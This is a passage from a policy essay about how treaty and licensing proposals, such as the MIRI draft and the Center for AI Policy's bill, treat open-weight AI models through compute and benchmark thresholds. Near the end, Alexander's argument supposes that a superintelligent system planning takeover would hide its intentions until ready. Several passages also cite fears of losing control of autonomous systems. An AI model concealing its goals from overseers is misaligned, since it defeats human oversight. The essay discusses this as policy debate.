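One reader thought the sixteen-chip limit was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to perform. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 chips. A cluster of that size would take around 50 years to match those runs, even if better algorithms cut the necessary computation tenfold. A drafter replied that most of the disagreement came from the training ceiling. The reader wanted to keep people from matching the leading models of 2025, while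 the draft is meant to keep training runs below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The higher limit would help people who run large open models at home or in a small office. If the memory limit rose in proportion, to 5,120 gigabytes, the compressed version of Kimi K3 would fit easily in an unmonitored cluster.

Other readers commented on the research restrictions in Article VIII. One argued that a ban on AI research would badly slow the alignment work that the halt is supposed to allow time for. Another welcomed the attempt but asked how officials would decide what to ban. A drafter replied that the team had no good answers yet about the article's details and might spend a couple of months on them. An open-source group that proposed specific wording would have had a good chance of being heard.

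### The Center for AI Policy's licensing proposal

The best record of drafters and open-model developers arguing over actual clauses dates from 2023 and concerns a national law. The Center for AI Policy (2023) introduced itself on the forum LessWrong as a new Washington group that wanted a federal authority to monitor AI hardware and license frontier models. It defined a model as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria, such as training on more than a trillion tokens or scoring above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The group was confident that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

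Critics quickly found that the token criterion covered almost every notable open model of the previous six months, including Llama, Falcon, RedPajama and StarCoder. The number of tokens is a poor guide to a model's power because developers can train a small model on a lot of text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP by the usual formula, so the proposal would have required a licence for a run that even the MIRI draft exempts.

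The exam criterion was also close to the scores of models already in use. Thomas Larsen, the group's executive director, said it had set the line just above the 68.9% scored by Meta's Llama 2, then the best open model. Larsen saw little point in regulating weaker models, since anyone could use Llama 2 instead. But volunteers had already fine-tuned dozens of versions of Llama 2 that scored above 70%. One critic searched Hugging Face for "Llama-2", found 3,276 models and asked whether the government would have to review each one.

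The same critic expected the rules to reach hobbyists who share image generators, but exaggerated in putting Stable Diffusion within a factor of ten of the token limit. One pass through two billion captions of about 20 tokens each comes to 40 billion tokens, a twenty-fifth of the one-trillion-token limit. The broader prediction was sound, though, because developers have since trained small models on far more than a trillion tokens.

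Larsen made several concessions, which he described as his personal opinions:

- He removed the criterion based on the amount of training data.
- He promised to exempt existing open-source models, since trying to withdraw them would be intractable.
- He planned a system of tiers in which developers in the lower ones would only have to report.

He defended the broad definition, arguing that nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the law had to give officials authority over some harmless models to be sure of including the dangerous ones. A fast track would quickly exempt models that were clearly safe, he said. He also changed the claim about who would be affected to "a few technical labs" and "people working with their models".

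### What the critics said next

One participant praised the group for publishing concrete numbers and then revising them. Another credited the new wording but thought it still hid how many people the proposal would affect, because many thousands worked with those companies' models. The most popular Llama 2 weights alone had more than 500,000 downloads. A third complained that the group had answered a criticism about open language models by pointing out that most AI developers work on something else.

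A reader suggested that the group had made an honest mistake. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, replied that such a mistake would also be damning, because an organisation that lobbies for regulation has a duty to research its proposals first. Another critic doubted that the rules would restrain the companies they were aimed at, arguing that OpenAI could treat fines as a business expense while independent developers would stop work and wait for permission.

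A practical objection also applies to the fast track. A critic predicted that an agency with authority over thousands of harmless models would either scrutinise them all and make itself hated, or approve everything without looking. At an hour per application, one official could review 3,276 applications in less than two years. By August 2025, however, developers had shared about 140,000 models derived from Llama, which at the same rate would occupy more than seventy officials for a year. An exemption that people have to apply for takes a lot of staff time when so many qualify, which is a good reason to write automatic exemptions wherever possible.

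Several participants proposed better thresholds. One suggested regulating only models that cost more than $10 million to train, and another wanted to regulate organisations with more than $100 million to spend on computing for AI. Another proposal was to define frontier AI as a percentage of the best current performance, with an agency resetting the threshold once a year. This would keep ordinary open models outside the rules as the leading companies advanced. A moving threshold wouldn't suit the MIRI draft, which aims to stop those advances. Even a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest training runs of 2025 would be about fifty times the draft's ceiling.

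The remaining disagreement was about future open models. Larsen thought that publishing models at the frontier was dangerous and that, during a global shutdown, someone could build human-level AI by improving the best open model. He therefore wanted the government to be able to stop open models from getting stronger. One critic replied that no story of a language model taking over had ever made sense to them. Another participant suspected that the argument about thresholds was a substitute for one about whether AI threatened humanity at all. A critic of the proposal largely agreed, and complained that safety campaigners were sacrificing things others valued to prevent dangers many didn't believe in.

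### What became of the proposal

The group published a full model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. The bill matched most of what Larsen had promised. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), it exempted existing systems and models below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold would at first only have to register their plans and test the model every month. If a model scored 80% on any listed benchmark, they would have to stop and apply for permits.

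The new threshold was an improvement for open developers. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so a similar new model would have needed no permission. The fast-track form could be no longer than two pages, and its examples included weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators. Open-source applicants could also avoid the application fee.

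The rules for "high-concern" models, the second-highest of four tiers, were much harder for open-source developers to meet. Developers needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Officials would score each deployment plan on criteria such as whether the developer could trace the model's use, prevent risky modifications and shut it down. A clause on open-source models required officials to weigh the benefits of transparent, collaborative development against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model, and forbade automatic decisions. Mowshowitz thought the clause made no sense. By his count, a model with published weights would completely fail five of the eight original deployment criteria, so an official who applied them honestly could never approve one.

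Few people argued about the bill at that level. Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers to read it, and only one other person, Jules Robins, took up the task. Robins liked the bill and worried mostly about whether it would work. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Duffield objects to permits as such, so the exemptions and the fast track don't answer his objection.

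The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post by a former staff member, counts 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and three cases in which offices accepted the group's changes to their own bills. It doesn't mention any member of Congress introducing the licensing bill. The group had come to regard the bill as very ambitious and was also promoting smaller measures, such as whistleblower protection. The group's *AI Policy Weekly #77* reports that in its last normal week a researcher finished estimating what the bill would cost companies and the government, the kind of work critics had wanted two years earlier.

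### The regulatory cliff

Ben Brooks makes the most developed argument against threshold exemptions in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025). Brooks is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and used to run public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He was writing about American bills and the EU's AI Act, not about a treaty.

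Brooks sees an unspoken agreement among companies that open models should be weaker than closed ones, and thinks badly designed exemptions would write it into law. He points to OpenAI, which published gpt-oss two days before releasing the stronger, closed GPT-5, and approved the open model partly because it was behind the frontier. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might not publish its most capable future ones.

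A law with a compute or cost threshold exempts small models. Above the threshold, the developer of an open model may become liable for what strangers do with it, under standards that legislators and courts interpret very differently. A closed developer can monitor customers, block accounts and keep control of the weights, but publishers of open weights can do none of this, so they have no clear way to comply. Brooks calls the threshold a "regulatory cliff". Rational developers would stay below it, leaving open models permanently behind closed ones.

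Users would then have to rent the best AI from a few companies, an outcome Brooks calls digital feudalism. They couldn't inspect a model for hidden faults before relying on it, adapt it fully to their own work or keep their data away from its developer. He accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But he wants governments to permit them by default and restrict them only when evidence makes governments confident of a risk they can't reduce more cheaply in another way. For example, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA instead of restricting a model with biological knowledge.

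Under the MIRI draft, the rules change abruptly at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At the efficiency Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3, a run 10% above that threshold costs about $3,600 more in chips than one 10% below, but only the larger run needs approval from two governments' inspectors. The threshold would apply to both open and closed developers, though, and neither could train above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Brooks's argument is much stronger against ControlAI's licences, because a closed developer can promise to shut its model down, which a publisher of weights can't do. Brooks's argument also applies to closed models that predate a treaty, since nobody could lawfully train an open equivalent during the halt.

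### The reply from supporters of limits

Mowshowitz argued a year before Brooks's essay that open models fail the tests for a good reason. If a model could help someone make a bioweapon, a sensible regulator would want its developer to be able to know who was using it, prevent dangerous changes and turn it off. A developer who publishes the weights deliberately gives up those abilities. Mowshowitz thinks the criteria are bad only if there is no serious danger. He challenged advocates of open weights to suggest another way to achieve the same aims, but none had done so.

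Mowshowitz returned to the point in August 2026, during the debate on the FRONTIER Act. He complained that critics still accused the bill of killing open source, even after supporters pointed out that in practice it restricted only the closed companies.

His argument is convincing for a model that is known to be dangerous, but it doesn't help anyone decide where the danger begins. Mowshowitz himself thought the bill's 10<sup>24</sup> threshold was too low. Brooks's suggestion of controlling DNA orders partly answers his challenge, at least for biological weapons. Such controls would do nothing about an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes, which is what the treaty drafters fear most. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a comment to the US government on open weights, dealt mainly with powerful autonomous systems and the risk of losing control of them.

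The best reply to Brooks's demand for confident evidence comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who doesn't want to ban open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argued that governments react strongly to disasters but hate preparing for them, so campaigners should press for early action only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. In his view, criminals who misuse open models will probably cause limited harm first, and governments will respond. But a superintelligent system planning to take control would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no useful warning.

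On this view, Brooks's standard of evidence is reasonable for hacking and perhaps for bioweapons, but a treaty on superintelligence can't wait until that standard is met. Critics can still dispute that superintelligence is likely. Brooks cites experts' wide disagreement about loss of control, which justifies doubt but hardly supports assuming that the risk is small.

One weakness in Alexander's case for waiting on misuse is that a government banning open weights after the first serious attack could not recall the model the attackers had used. He relies partly on closed models' lead, which he puts at roughly six months, to give defenders time to prepare. He also admits that biological attacks are so rare that AI might become very good at assisting them before anyone tried.

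### Which critics a better clause could satisfy

| Critic | Responding to | Main target | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenters on LessWrong, 2023 | Center for AI Policy's proposal | Definition of frontier AI | For some, a threshold based on cost or computing budget |
| Duffield, 2024 | Center for AI Policy's model bill | Permits | Removing the permits |
| Brooks, 2025 | American bills and the EU's AI Act | Thresholds | Duties that a publisher of weights can meet |
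| A reader, November 2025 | MIRI draft | Sixteen-chip limit | A limit of about 64 chips |
| Lambert, April 2026 | Calls to restrict open weights after Claude Mythos | The estimate of risk | Better evidence of danger |
| Companies' open letter, July 2026 | Possible American limits | Any ban on open weights | A commitment not to ban them |

Of these critics, only the reader of the MIRI draft was responding to a treaty, and that reader was not arguing for open models. Negotiators could still learn from the others. They could address much of Brooks's objection by listing exactly what developers must do before releasing weights and ending their duties at release, but they would have to accept the risk of later misuse. The 2023 commenters who objected to the token count got most of what they wanted when the group moved to a compute threshold.

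The companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, leaves less room for compromise. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories. The companies admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they reject prohibition. They argue that defenders need capable models too, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In a 2023 essay, Howard argued similarly, preferring to regulate harmful applications.

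Their position conflicts with the MIRI draft less than it first appears to, because the draft has no rule against publishing a lawfully trained model. But the letter also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's output, which the draft would limit for everyone. Companies that want open models near the frontier would also gain little from a right to publish if the treaty kept the models they could publish weak.

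Lambert disputes the danger itself. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, some people argued that an open model with the same hacking ability would arrive before the world's software was ready for it. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called this "misguided open-weight fearmongering" that lumped together too many unknowns. New evidence could strengthen or weaken such a view, and some older scepticism has already held up poorly. One commenter in 2023 dismissed the risk from language models on the grounds that they could not plan or pursue objectives. Models built on the same basic design now carry out long programming tasks alone. Brooks's judgement that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages also predates Mythos.

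Critics also have some reason to doubt the drafters' intentions. Alexander knows of no AI safety organisation that makes opposing open weights central to its campaigning, and says that those whose policies would harm open models treat the harm as collateral damage. That fits the MIRI draft fairly well. But Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, list the release of open-source software among the ways AI companies have undermined American national security. An open-source developer who read that would probably not trust an exemption that the regulator ControlAI proposes could withdraw.

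### Supporters of open models who accept some limits

Brooks would accept considerable regulation before release. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations, share the results with the American and British government institutes and document why they decided to publish. He notes that big technology companies have resisted similar duties, and he sees few good public-interest arguments for their resistance. He would also restrict technology whose only plausible use is unlawful. His proposal resembles the audits in Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but the treaty would let governments stop a model during development, which Brooks would allow only on much stronger grounds.

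A more worried supporter wrote *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a 2025 LessWrong post that criticises forecasts of AI's next few years for leaving out open models. Its author calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and doesn't favour regulating open models yet, but wants people to look for alternatives to global regulation while there is time. The author also points out that any halt, by slowing the leading companies, may reduce the danger of losing control of their models but give criminals and hostile states more years to use open models for weapons.

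A commenter on that post thought governments could perhaps prevent training runs costing billions of dollars, but not cheap ones by individual researchers. The commenter cited a team that had spent about $4,500 fine-tuning a very small model until it competed with frontier models at school mathematics. At the chip prices used earlier, $4,500 buys between 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so the MIRI draft would let anyone do such fine-tuning without approval. The commenter still wanted a global halt "with teeth", having found no safer plan.

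Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, but it also takes a middle position. In response to the companies' letter, it said it had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The strongest open models may soon fail that condition, since Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

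Some people in the industry evidently see no conflict between open weights and international limits. OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among 1,324 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, according to Willison. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A company can consistently want both the freedom to publish today's models and a way to slow the creation of much stronger ones. Treaty drafters who want open-source supporters to comment on their clauses could reasonably start with people who hold both views.
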